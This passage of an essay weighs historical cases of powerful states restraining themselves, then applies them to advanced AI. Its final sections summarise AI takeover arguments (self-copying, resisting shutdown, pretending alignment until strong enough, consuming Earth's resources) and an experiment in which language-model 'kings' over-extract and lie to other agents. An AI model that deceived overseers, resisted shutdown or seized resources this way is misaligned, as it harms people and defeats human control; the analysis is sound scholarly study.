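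These cases are famous because they lasted, so they can't tell us how often unequal peoples become partners.

### Small states beside large ones today

Many small states now border much larger ones without fearing conquest. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and no army. It has shared a customs area with Switzerland since the 1920s, and the Swiss have shown no interest in annexing it. Neither need nor rivalry seems to explain this. Fazal found that states almost stopped being eliminated by conquest after 1945, which suggests a general change.

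Small states get some of their protection from outsiders. Luxembourg was neutral by treaty when Germany invaded it in 1914 and 1940, and it now relies on a military alliance instead. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. International recognition may also help. Bhutan joined the United Nations in 1971 and is still independent, while India annexed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim, an Indian protectorate without a UN seat, in 1975. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two kingdoms and many Sikkimese wanted to be rid of their king.

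A state can be safe from conquest and still be unable to refuse its neighbour's terms. In 1962 France wanted to stop its citizens from avoiding tax by moving to Monaco. President de Gaulle set up customs posts at the border, and the next year Monaco agreed that most French citizens living there would pay French income tax.

Iceland did better against Britain. It had about 220,000 people and no army when it claimed the fishing grounds within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1975. Its coastguard cut the nets of British trawlers, and Britain sent warships. Iceland then threatened to close a base that the United States used to track Soviet submarines, and in 1976 Britain gave way. Britain has made no attempt to take the waters back, even since the Americans closed the base in 2006, though by the simple rule Iceland should have lost them when the Cold War ended. By 2006 most coastal states,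 including Britain, had adopted the 200-mile limit, so attacking Iceland's claim would have put Britain's own at risk.

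## When the stronger party holds back

Britain had selfish reasons to respect Iceland's fishing limit. In many other celebrated examples of restraint, the stronger party could not have taken the gain it seemed to give up, or was afraid to try.

Restraint should therefore count as voluntary only if the stronger party could have taken the gain, knew that it could, lost something real by holding back, and was free to choose otherwise. The last condition is hard to apply to a country, since a government may hold back only because its voters insist. The government is then compelled but the country isn't, and the test is whether those voters bear the loss. Kaufmann and Pape use a similar standard in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. They require that a policy harm the country's material interests on balance, that many citizens know this, and that the policy's strongest supporters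 bear part of the loss.

### Kings who accepted limits

In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying the bankers who had lent him money, and they had no good way to make him pay. In 1688 William of Orange invaded from the Netherlands and drove out James II, Charles's brother and successor. Parliament offered William the throne together with a declaration that the crown could not raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights. Lenders seem to have trusted that commitment, since the government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

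William needed Parliament's money for his war against France, and the limits on his power helped him borrow more, so his restraint was not voluntary. North and Weingast themselves attribute the reforms to the winners' desire to protect their own wealth.

Historians also dispute how much changed. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply to the paper with the same main title, show that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and at times rose in the decades after 1688. Other critics say that the important reforms came gradually before the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers them by pointing to a different set of reforms, which he considers revolutionary even though they had precedents.

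Whoever is right about the lenders, the limits on the king protected only people with some influence over Parliament. In 1698 Parliament opened the African slave trade to all English merchants, and the next year it banned Ireland from exporting woollen cloth to foreign countries.

### Why the rich shared the vote

Parliament's later decision to let poorer men vote looks more generous. About 12 percent of British men could vote before the Reform Act of 1832. The share rose to 17 percent after that act, 33 percent after the next in 1867 and about 55 percent in 1884. Parliament gave the vote to all adult men in 1918.

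Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did this to prevent revolution. An elite facing an angry crowd can offer money instead of votes, but the crowd knows that the payments may stop once it has gone home. Suppose that the elite can pay the poor at most 10 a year, that the poor have a discount factor of 0.9, and that a revolution would be worth 60 to them. If they had the vote they would take the 10 every year, which is worth 100. If they rely on a promise, they get 10 now, and later only in years when they can threaten revolt again. Write $q$ for the chance of that in any given year. The promise is then worth

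$$10 + \frac{0.9 \times 10q}{1-0.9} = 10 + 90q.$$

When $q$ is 0.2, the promise is worth 28, so only the vote will prevent a revolution. When $q$ is 0.7, it is worth 73, and the elite can pay the poor and keep power. A well-organised working class may therefore have to wait longer for democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy.

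There is good evidence that fear mattered. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Swing riots, a farm labourers' uprising that peaked between the elections of 1830 and 1831. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates. Their lowest estimate is that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. Nearby riots did not predict the 1830 result, which suggests that the riots did not simply happen in areas that already favoured reform.

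An earlier paper by Aidt and Franck complicates this. It finds that members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in response to meetings and petitions rather than violence. But the pattern extends beyond England. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution in each European country from 1820 to 1938, and found strong support for the theory.

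Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that much of the elite would have gained from a wider vote even without a threat. Suppose a town has 100 voters and £1,000 to spend. A politician can give 30 undecided voters favours worth about £33 each, or build a sewer worth £8 to everyone. He chooses the favours, and the other 70 voters get nothing. If 1,000 people could vote and 300 of them were undecided, the same money would buy favours worth only about £3 each, so the sewer would win him more votes. The 70 voters would then each gain £8, which gives them good reason to extend the vote.

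British cities badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890. Poor relief, however, fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to under 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. That fall is hard to reconcile with the theory that the elite was buying off a revolution, though Lizzeri and Persico say that fear of revolution and demand for public services may both have played a part.

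Members of Parliament also thought about their own seats. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses votes in the House of Commons to estimate how many men each member wanted to enfranchise. Liberals, who could expect support from new voters, wanted a far wider franchise than Conservatives. Members from more unequal constituencies, where the rich had more to lose by sharing power, wanted a narrower one. Basu and colleagues regard public works as a result of reform, not its purpose. They find that many Conservatives accepted votes for all men only after the First World War had made it harder to exclude anyone.

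All these explanations give the elite a selfish reason to share power. Women's suffrage is a more plausible example of restraint. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that it came mostly from changing values, since the suffragettes planted bombs but never threatened a revolution. They add that it redistributed little money from rich to poor, so the men who granted it gave up less than they had in earlier reforms.

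### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its monopoly was temporary, which gave it a reason to attack before the monopoly ended. Some people, including Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, openly wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of nuclear weapons. President Truman never made that threat.

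But the United States had very few bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948. When David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, briefed Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled and ready for use. Only a few dozen bombers could carry one. The American armed forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and the Soviet army was within reach of western Europe.

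In May 1949 a committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed the US plan for bombing 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. For most of its nuclear monopoly the United States probably could not have imposed its terms, though it could have done terrible harm. The case does not meet the first condition until at least 1949, when the stockpile reached about 170 bombs.

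Moral objections also played some part. Lilienthal recorded Truman saying in 1948 that the bomb was unlike other weapons because it killed women and children. Truman had still approved the use of two bombs on Japanese cities, so his revulsion had limits. When American officials reviewed their strategy in 1950, they rejected a surprise attack both because it probably wouldn't be decisive and because many Americans would find it repugnant. Since both reasons led to the same decision, we can't tell whether the moral objection would have been enough by itself.

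### The norm against conquest

Strong states have annexed much less territory since the 1940s. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a treaty that outlawed war, and the United Nations Charter of 1945, which built on it. They calculate that states conquered an average of about 295,000 square kilometres a year between 1816 and 1928, around eleven times the area of Crimea. After 1948 the average fell to about 15,000, and the number of conquests fell from more than one a year to about one every four years. The decline agrees with Fazal's count of vanished states.

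At about the same time, other changes also took place: nuclear weapons and American alliances made attacks more dangerous, nationalism made occupied peoples harder to govern, and trade gave countries another way to get what land produces. The political scientist Dan Altman tried to separate these influences by looking at smaller conquests. In a study published in 2020, he found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare but that states kept seizing small areas, often ones with no inhabitants or no garrison, where the victim was less likely to fight back.

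If leaders had come to think that conquest was wrong, small seizures should have become rare as well. Altman's finding suggests leaders were mostly avoiding war. Hathaway and Shapiro could reply that the norm deters conquest because other governments now withhold recognition and impose sanctions on the conqueror. That may well be true, and it would make the norm valuable to weak countries. But a state that refrains from conquest because it fears sanctions is not showing voluntary restraint.

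Russia and the United States have both challenged the norm against taking territory by force in recent years. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and still held about a fifth of Ukraine at the start of 2026. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. In 2025 President Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, by force. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs against eight European countries over the island, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. Allies and members of his own party had opposed him, so his backing down is weak evidence of restraint.

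Earlier that month, American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flown him to New York. The United States did not annex any territory. A norm against taking territory does not protect a weak country from a stronger one that wants to choose its government.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Compared with the states around them, the peoples who live in near isolation in Brazil and India are about as weak as Hume's imaginary creatures. Brazil has more than 100 reports of such groups in the Amazon. Until 1987 its officials tried to contact them, often by leaving metal tools as gifts, and epidemics tended to follow. Officials contacted the Panará in 1973, as a new road approached their land. Two years later, only 79 of several hundred were alive.

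Sydney Possuelo, who had led expeditions to contact isolated peoples, helped persuade Brazil's government to stop them. Brazil now leaves these peoples alone unless they seek contact or are in immediate danger, and it bars outsiders from their land. One reserve, the Javari Valley, is about the size of Austria.

India also holds back from using force on North Sentinel Island, though it could easily land troops there. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, and its inhabitants, perhaps 50 to 200 people, shoot arrows at visitors. Officials used to bring them coconuts but ended regular visits in the 1990s. When the islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018, India neither punished them nor recovered his body.

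North Sentinel meets three of the conditions easily, but the island has little that India wants, so India gives up little by leaving it alone. Great Nicobar, some 500 kilometres further south, is valuable because it lies near a major shipping route. In 2022 India's government approved a port, an airport and a new town there, which would require clearing about 130 square kilometres of forest. A few hundred Shompen, many of whom avoid outsiders, live on the island.

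Brazil's policy is the stronger example because the land contains timber and gold that other Brazilians want. The state has given up revenue, although it is also under constitutional and foreign pressure to protect these peoples. Enforcement varies with the government. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, opposed new Indigenous reserves and weakened the agency that guards them. In 2022 men involved in illegal fishing murdered Bruno Pereira, an expert on isolated peoples, and the journalist Dom Phillips near the Javari Valley. That August a man died in a forest reserve in Rondônia after living there alone for about 26 years. He was the last of his people, and ranchers had probably killed most of the others.

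### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the hardest case to explain by self-interest. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and at the end of that period British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in the sugar colonies. The navy pursued other countries' slave ships until the 1860s.

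Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years. The items in their table add up to 1.95 percent. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

The British also seem to have known that abolition cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament promised slaveholders £20 million in compensation, although the public wanted lower taxes. Until 1846, shoppers paid at least £5 million a year more because of duties that protected sugar from the British colonies, where the workers were now free.

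Lester, a historian, objects that some British commentators present the 1.78 percent as the cost of the naval patrols. Naval, diplomatic and legal work together cost only 0.05 percent, and compensation to slaveholders another 0.09 percent. Most of the rest is money that Britain could have made by continuing to trade in slaves and exploit them. Lester is right that this was not spending, but it belongs in the calculation here because restraint means giving up such profits. These lost profits are also the least certain part, because nobody knows how British sugar would have fared if the slave trade had continued.

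According to Kaufmann and Pape, the rapid growth of the slave trade discredits historians' earlier argument that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. The theory that Britain wanted to deny slaves to its competitors once it had none itself fits the West Indian planters, but they had little influence left by the time Britain put serious pressure on other countries in the late 1830s. Foreign governments did not force Britain to act either, and France and the United States suspected that its patrols against the slave trade were a pretext for controlling the seas.

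Kaufmann and Pape find the explanation in domestic politics. Most of the campaign's support came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from the universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as one corrupt system, and many believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Respect for Africans as equals played a smaller part. Most campaigners knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn the people they freed into pious and productive workers.

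After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, which was usually more than the gap between the two main parties. Governments that cared little about slavery gave way to antislavery campaigners because resisting them was riskier. When the Whig government proposed in 1841 to lower the duties on foreign sugar, much of which enslaved people grew, thirty-three of its own members abandoned it and it fell. The campaigners lost in 1846, when Parliament equalised the duties, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose. Research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), finds that ideology was the main reason members of Parliament voted against ending the patrols.

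Voters thus put British governments under pressure, but they also paid higher taxes and more for sugar. Many of them acted partly from fear, but they feared punishment by God rather than by any human enemy. This case comes closer to passing the test than any other here.

Britain still coerced weaker peoples while it campaigned against the slave trade. In the same years it went to war with China over opium. Lester reports that until 1834 officials forced at least 8,000 of the captives whom the navy took off slave ships into military service, and bound others to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. Lester also reports that Britain shipped some 15,000 people from Sierra Leone to the sugar colonies after emancipation left those colonies short of labour. The patrols stopped only a fraction of the trade. According to The Conversation, the navy released nearly 200,000 people, while slavers took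 an estimated 3.2 million from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The trade fell most after British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850 and Brazil began to enforce its own ban.

### Generosity in the laboratory

Generosity can rarely be separated from other motives in real events, but it can be in an experiment. In a dictator game, one person gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined the results of more than 100 such experiments. On average, people gave away about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything.

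People in the standard dictator game often give away money they could keep, but the game doesn't let them take from the other person, as conquerors can. In a 2007 study, the economist John List added that option. About 70 percent of people gave something when they could only give, but only about 10 percent did when they could also take up to $5.

People may also give because they know a researcher is watching. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer handed casino chips to people waiting at Las Vegas bus stops, near a stranger they could have shared them with. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment gave the stranger anything.

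Samuel Bendahan and co-authors (2015) tested how power affects people by letting some participants, the leaders, decide how much they and their followers would earn. Some choices increased the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. Leaders made these choices more often when they had more followers and when they had more ways to favour themselves. In a second experiment, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

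We can't predict how an empire will behave from the percentages in these games. The participants, often students, divide small windfalls with people much like themselves. They don't have rivals, soldiers to pay or a theory that the other side is inferior. Larger sums seem to reduce giving only a little, but no experiment has stakes close to those of seizing a province rich in gold. Sympathy can also be stronger outside the laboratory, where people may live beside those they have power over. The comparisons within the experiments are more useful than the averages, and they give little reason to expect more generosity from someone who can take more and answers to fewer people.

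### Who argued for restraint

Fear, profit and pressure from within explain almost all of the limits on the English crown and most of the wider vote for men. Real restraint may have played some part during the nuclear monopoly and in the decline of conquest, but it is hard to separate from the danger of acting otherwise. The protection of isolated peoples is real, though it weakens where their land is valuable. Only the campaign against the slave trade involved a large sacrifice over decades, and Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. Voluntary restraint does exist, but a weak people would be unwise to count on it when the stakes are high.

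Those who argued for restraint were usually a minority, and they often had some personal reason to care. Possuelo had seen what contact did, and the Dissenters lived under the same church and aristocracy that defended the planters. Around 1800, William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, could count on only about thirty committed members of the House of Commons. The abolitionists succeeded once larger factions needed their approval or their supporters' votes. In 1945 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb urged the American government not to drop it on Japan without warning, but they had no such leverage and the government went ahead.

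Restraint that depends on a faction can also end when the faction loses power. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in the colonies in the 1790s, partly because enslaved people had already revolted in Saint-Domingue, its richest colony. Napoleon reversed the policy in 1802. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated the army he sent, and the colony became independent as Haiti. In Guadeloupe his troops won, and slavery lasted until 1848.

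## Whether advanced AI fits the historical pattern

Both sides were human in all of these encounters, but some AI researchers expect the same pattern if one side is a machine that outperforms people at almost everything. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. His 2025 paper with Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, says that strong imbalances of power between human groups have "generally turned out badly for the underdog". The paper argues that deals tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, as between two countries with nuclear weapons. An AI that was still too weak to take over might make a deal that benefited both sides, but it would probably keep the deal only until it was strong enough to break it. Humanity would then face the same commitment problem as the valley's elders.

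Bengio and colleagues make the historical claim in one sentence and count no cases. Other writers list precedents, usually Cortés and Pizarro, the British in Australia, the East India Company and the partition of Africa, and sometimes a coup such as the Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd in 1917. People who compile such lists are looking for takeovers, so they have no reason to include Vietnam after 1428, the hunters around Hudson Bay or the expeditions that starved. Kokotajlo concluded from the conquistadors that a small, well-organised force can take over a much larger society. The lists show this too, but they can't show how often it happens.

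### The argument step by step

The full argument has three premises: AI will become far stronger than humanity, its aims will conflict with human aims, and past encounters between unequal human groups are the right reference class for predicting what happens next. If all three are true, and the stronger group usually dominated in those encounters, AI will probably dominate humanity.

Intelligence alone would not make AI stronger in the relevant sense, just as it did not free the clever slave of Roman comedy. AI systems already surpass the best people at many intellectual tasks, but people can still switch them off. Bengio and colleagues describe how that might change. An AI could copy itself onto other computers, pay people to work for it, break into critical infrastructure and influence political leaders. With good enough robots, it could eventually do without human help.

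The usual argument for conflicting aims starts from the fact that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. At a conference in August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals: staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025). Such an AI would resist being switched off even if it had nothing against people, just as the Georgia planters didn't need to hate the Cherokee to want their land.

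This describes a tendency rather than a law. Most people want to stay alive and would like more control over their lives, yet few try to seize a country, because they care about other things or expect to fail. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend. According to a Lawfare review of a book that predicts human extinction, it is an open question how difficult alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

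### What is new about AI

The weakest part of the argument is its choice of past conquerors as the reference class for AI, because AI differs from them in several ways, some of which make domination more likely and some less.

People have some influence over an AI's aims, whereas the Aztecs had none over what Cortés wanted. Developers train an AI on a vast amount of human writing and then reward it for behaviour they approve of. People have shaped an animal's aims before, by breeding dogs, but dogs never became the stronger party.

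Training can fail without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI may learn a goal that leads it to behave well in every test and badly afterwards, or may pretend to share its makers' aims until it no longer needs to. Learning from human writing offers limited reassurance, because that writing contains deception and ambition as well as kindness and fairness, and every conqueror had human values of some kind. The more closely an AI resembled people, the more relevant the history of people with unchecked power would be.

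With AI, the weaker side can also decide whether the stronger one will exist at all, whereas nobody in Tenochtitlán could have stopped Spain from building ships. Instead of powerful AI agents, Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing its own goals. But humanity doesn't decide as a single body, because companies and governments compete, and each may gain from building a stronger AI while everyone shares the danger. Tlaxcala likewise had its own good reasons to help Cortés, and the result was Spanish rule over all of Mexico.

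Two other differences favour the AI. Cortés had to wait for ships to bring more Spaniards, but an AI could add copies of itself as fast as it could get computers to run them. It might also gain its advantage quickly. Māori had decades to buy muskets and learn to build forts that could withstand artillery, and the Comanche had time to become a major power. If an AI's lead grew over months, people would have little time to adapt. But computers need electricity and factories, and adding more of either takes time.

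Copies of one AI might also be more united than any empire, without the kind of divisions among the powerful that helped Tlaxcala and the campaign against the slave trade. But several companies are building different AI systems, whose aims may differ enough for people to find allies among them.

Disease was one cause of past conquests, but an AI carries no germs. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that a sufficiently capable one might design biological weapons. An AI also has no use for pasture or cropland as such, so it would not compete for land as settlers did, but it would need energy, minerals and somewhere to put its machines.

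### When nobody needs your work

An AI that wanted to grow would at first need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Those people would have the leverage of workers whom a ruler can't replace, and a patient AI would have a reason to keep them alive. That leverage and that reason would disappear once machines could do the same work more cheaply. The Congo rubber companies similarly had less reason to keep their workers alive as the vines ran out, though unlike such an AI, they couldn't manufacture new ones.

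Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their central prediction: people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. A page in the book's online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, answers one objection by pointing out that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, after engines replaced horses. The remaining horses survived because they were still useful or because people liked them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would likewise survive only if they were useful to a superintelligent AI or mattered to it, and they expect neither to be true.

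In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI could turn the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner than humans are. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, noting that conquered peoples' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

This is a prediction of displacement rather than exploitation. The AI would want electricity and raw materials, not human work, so it would gain nothing from dealing with people and have no reason to exploit them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

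*AGI will not make labor worthless* rejects the comparison between workers and the horses that engines replaced. It argues that engines could replace horses completely but people and AIs are not perfect substitutes, and that people own the AIs and will spend the profits on things other people make. The first argument depends on how capable AI becomes. The second assumes that ownership would survive a large shift in power, but the Cherokee lost their land despite winning in the Supreme Court.

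Work for horses also increased for much of the nineteenth century, because railways brought more freight and passengers that horses had to carry to and from stations. So if AI raises demand for human work for a time, that would be weak evidence about what happens later.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a conqueror who doesn't need people has one less major reason to keep them alive. But that alone doesn't mean an AI would kill them. India needs nothing from the people of North Sentinel and leaves them alone, partly because it wants little from their island. The danger grows when the stronger side wants the place where the weaker side lives, as on Great Nicobar. The prediction therefore depends on an AI wanting nearly everything on Earth, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Another page of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome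 is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources.

The prediction also requires an AI to be almost completely indifferent to people. Mild goodwill can protect the weaker side when the stronger has little to gain, and an AI that already controlled vast resources might gain little by taking what people need to live. So a great deal depends on whether training leaves an AI with a little concern for people or none. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a little concern is unlikely if companies race to build superintelligence. Nobody has yet trained a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence either way.

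Even if advanced AI cared a little about people, it might not give them what they want. People who like their horses still keep them in stables and decide whether they breed.

### Ants, bees and gorillas

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) answers that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects out of crops and sealing small cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge. People couldn't get this work by force, because they could only kill the ants and take their crumbs.

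Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. Even if ants had no skills, both sides would gain if people could offer them honey in the garden for leaving the house. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them. Grace accepts that AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people can, and that people would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. But this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and people might remain useful for small jobs for a while.

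That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large gap in power makes trade pointless, but it is less reassuring about what the terms would be. Grace's example of a deal that needs few shared concepts is "go over there and we won't kill you". The United States had no trouble communicating with the Cherokee, and the treaty of 1835 was much like that deal.

Humans treat some species very differently from others. They protect honeybees because crops need pollination, mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Optimists point out that humans have never tried to wipe out most species, and that a more capable AI would also find it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them. But humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, mostly by using their habitats. Bengio and colleagues compare AI to an invasive species because companies design it to do what people do, so it would compete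 with us more directly than we compete with plankton.

Animals' relations with humans vary so much that it is easy to choose an example that fits one's expectations. Gorillas depend on human decisions for their survival, while most plankton have no direct dealings with people. Animals that use the same places and resources as humans are probably better guides to how humans might fare alongside advanced AI, and many of those animals have done badly. Dogs are the main exception, but people bred them to be good company, and in many places people kill strays.

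### A mother and her baby

Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people. According to Rogelberg, he told the August 2025 conference that the only case in which a less intelligent side keeps some control over a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He therefore wants companies to give AI something like maternal instincts. He thinks most AI "mothers" wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. According to Entrepreneur, he also said that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

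Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls the theory strange. One problem is that the example is not unique. Clever employees often obey duller managers, and the scientists who built the atomic bomb worked for politicians who knew far less physics. In those cases the less intelligent side had money, law or force behind it. A baby has none of these, and it controls its mother only in the sense that she responds when it cries. If she decides to move abroad, the baby goes too. The mother resembles Pettit's kindly master, except that her motive for kindness is much stronger.

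Human mothers have this motive because, over a very long time, those who cared for their babies left more descendants. AI has not gone through similar selection, so engineers would have to produce the motive through training. Even among humans, some parents neglect or abandon their children. Relatives or courts can then step in, but nobody could do that for humanity if AI neglected it. Babies also grow up, while humanity might stay dependent indefinitely.

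Hinton has a good argument that such concern might last once an AI had it. An agent that cares about people has a reason not to let anyone remove that concern, since people would suffer if it were lost. Conquered peoples had to hope for a faction like the Dissenters, whose support could fade. If engineers could build real concern into an AI, it might be more dependable than such a faction's support. The result would still be domination, because people could not contest the AI's decisions, but they might live very well.

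### Putting numbers on the comparison

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the danger from base rates, meaning how often comparable events had led to extinction or how much the newcomer had taken over. The reference classes were much more intelligent or otherwise newly capable species, other possible causes of human extinction such as asteroids, major inventions, governments and corporations, existing AI systems, and faulty products. Different ways of combining these classes gave a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The average was about 0.03 percent or 4 percent, depending on the type of average. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent.

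The range is so wide partly because it isn't clear what kind of thing AI is, and the same extinctions give a different rate for each group it might be compared with. About half of all species of megafauna, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out after humans arrived, which suggests a rate of 50 percent if AI resembles humans. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6 percent. Among some 450 species of primate, the average is about 0.1 percent.

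One of the estimates from inventions treats each broad category of dangerous invention as a trial. Before looking at any evidence, it assumes that the average chance of extinction is one half. After $n$ trials without an extinction, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{2+2n},$$

which is 5 percent for nine trials. The absence of extinctions is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it.

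None of the classes contains encounters between human societies. Freitas-Groff considered using figures on the disappearance of Indigenous peoples, such as a forecast that 90 percent of minority languages will die out, but left them out because much of this disappearance is absorption or assimilation rather than extinction. That is a fair reason to exclude them from an estimate of extinction, but they could still have informed the estimate of how much AI would take over, since a people can survive and lose control of its land and government. The exercise therefore doesn't test what Bengio and colleagues say about human history.

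Two of its results bear on the historical comparison. The estimated share of resources that AI would control is much higher than the estimated chance of extinction. Similarly, human conquerors took over far more peoples than they exterminated. The other result concerns speed. Humans seem to have wiped out between 62 and 80 percent of megafauna species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only between 11 and 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had evolved alongside them. Climate may explain part of the difference, but if sudden arrival explains most of it, an AI that gained its abilities gradually would be less dangerous than one that gained them all at once.

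Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, and its figures shouldn't be used as forecasts. They are more useful for showing which comparisons lead to a high or low number. Only the megafauna comparison gives an extinction rate of around half or more.

### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied how AI systems behave when one of them has power over the others. In each group, four agents running on the same language model shared a pool worth $120. Each agent could take up to $30 a round, for up to twelve rounds. If less than $12 remained after a round, the pool collapsed and the game ended. Otherwise, it doubled, up to a limit of $120. The four could therefore take a combined $60 from a full pool each round and it would still refill completely.

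Each agent had an incentive to take too much. An agent earned $1 for every $3 it took from the pool. Each of the four agents also earned a quarter of the money left in the pool, so taking $3 cost each of them 75 cents. The agent that took it gained 25 cents overall in that round, and the other three lost $2.25 in total.

Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that remained. In another version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. Across eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie. In the six models for which Borah analysed the announcements, kings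 gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

The models differed widely in how they behaved as king when they couldn't lie.

| Model | Average amount the king took in the first round | Average number of rounds the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $12.60 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | $28.80 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 | 1.0 |

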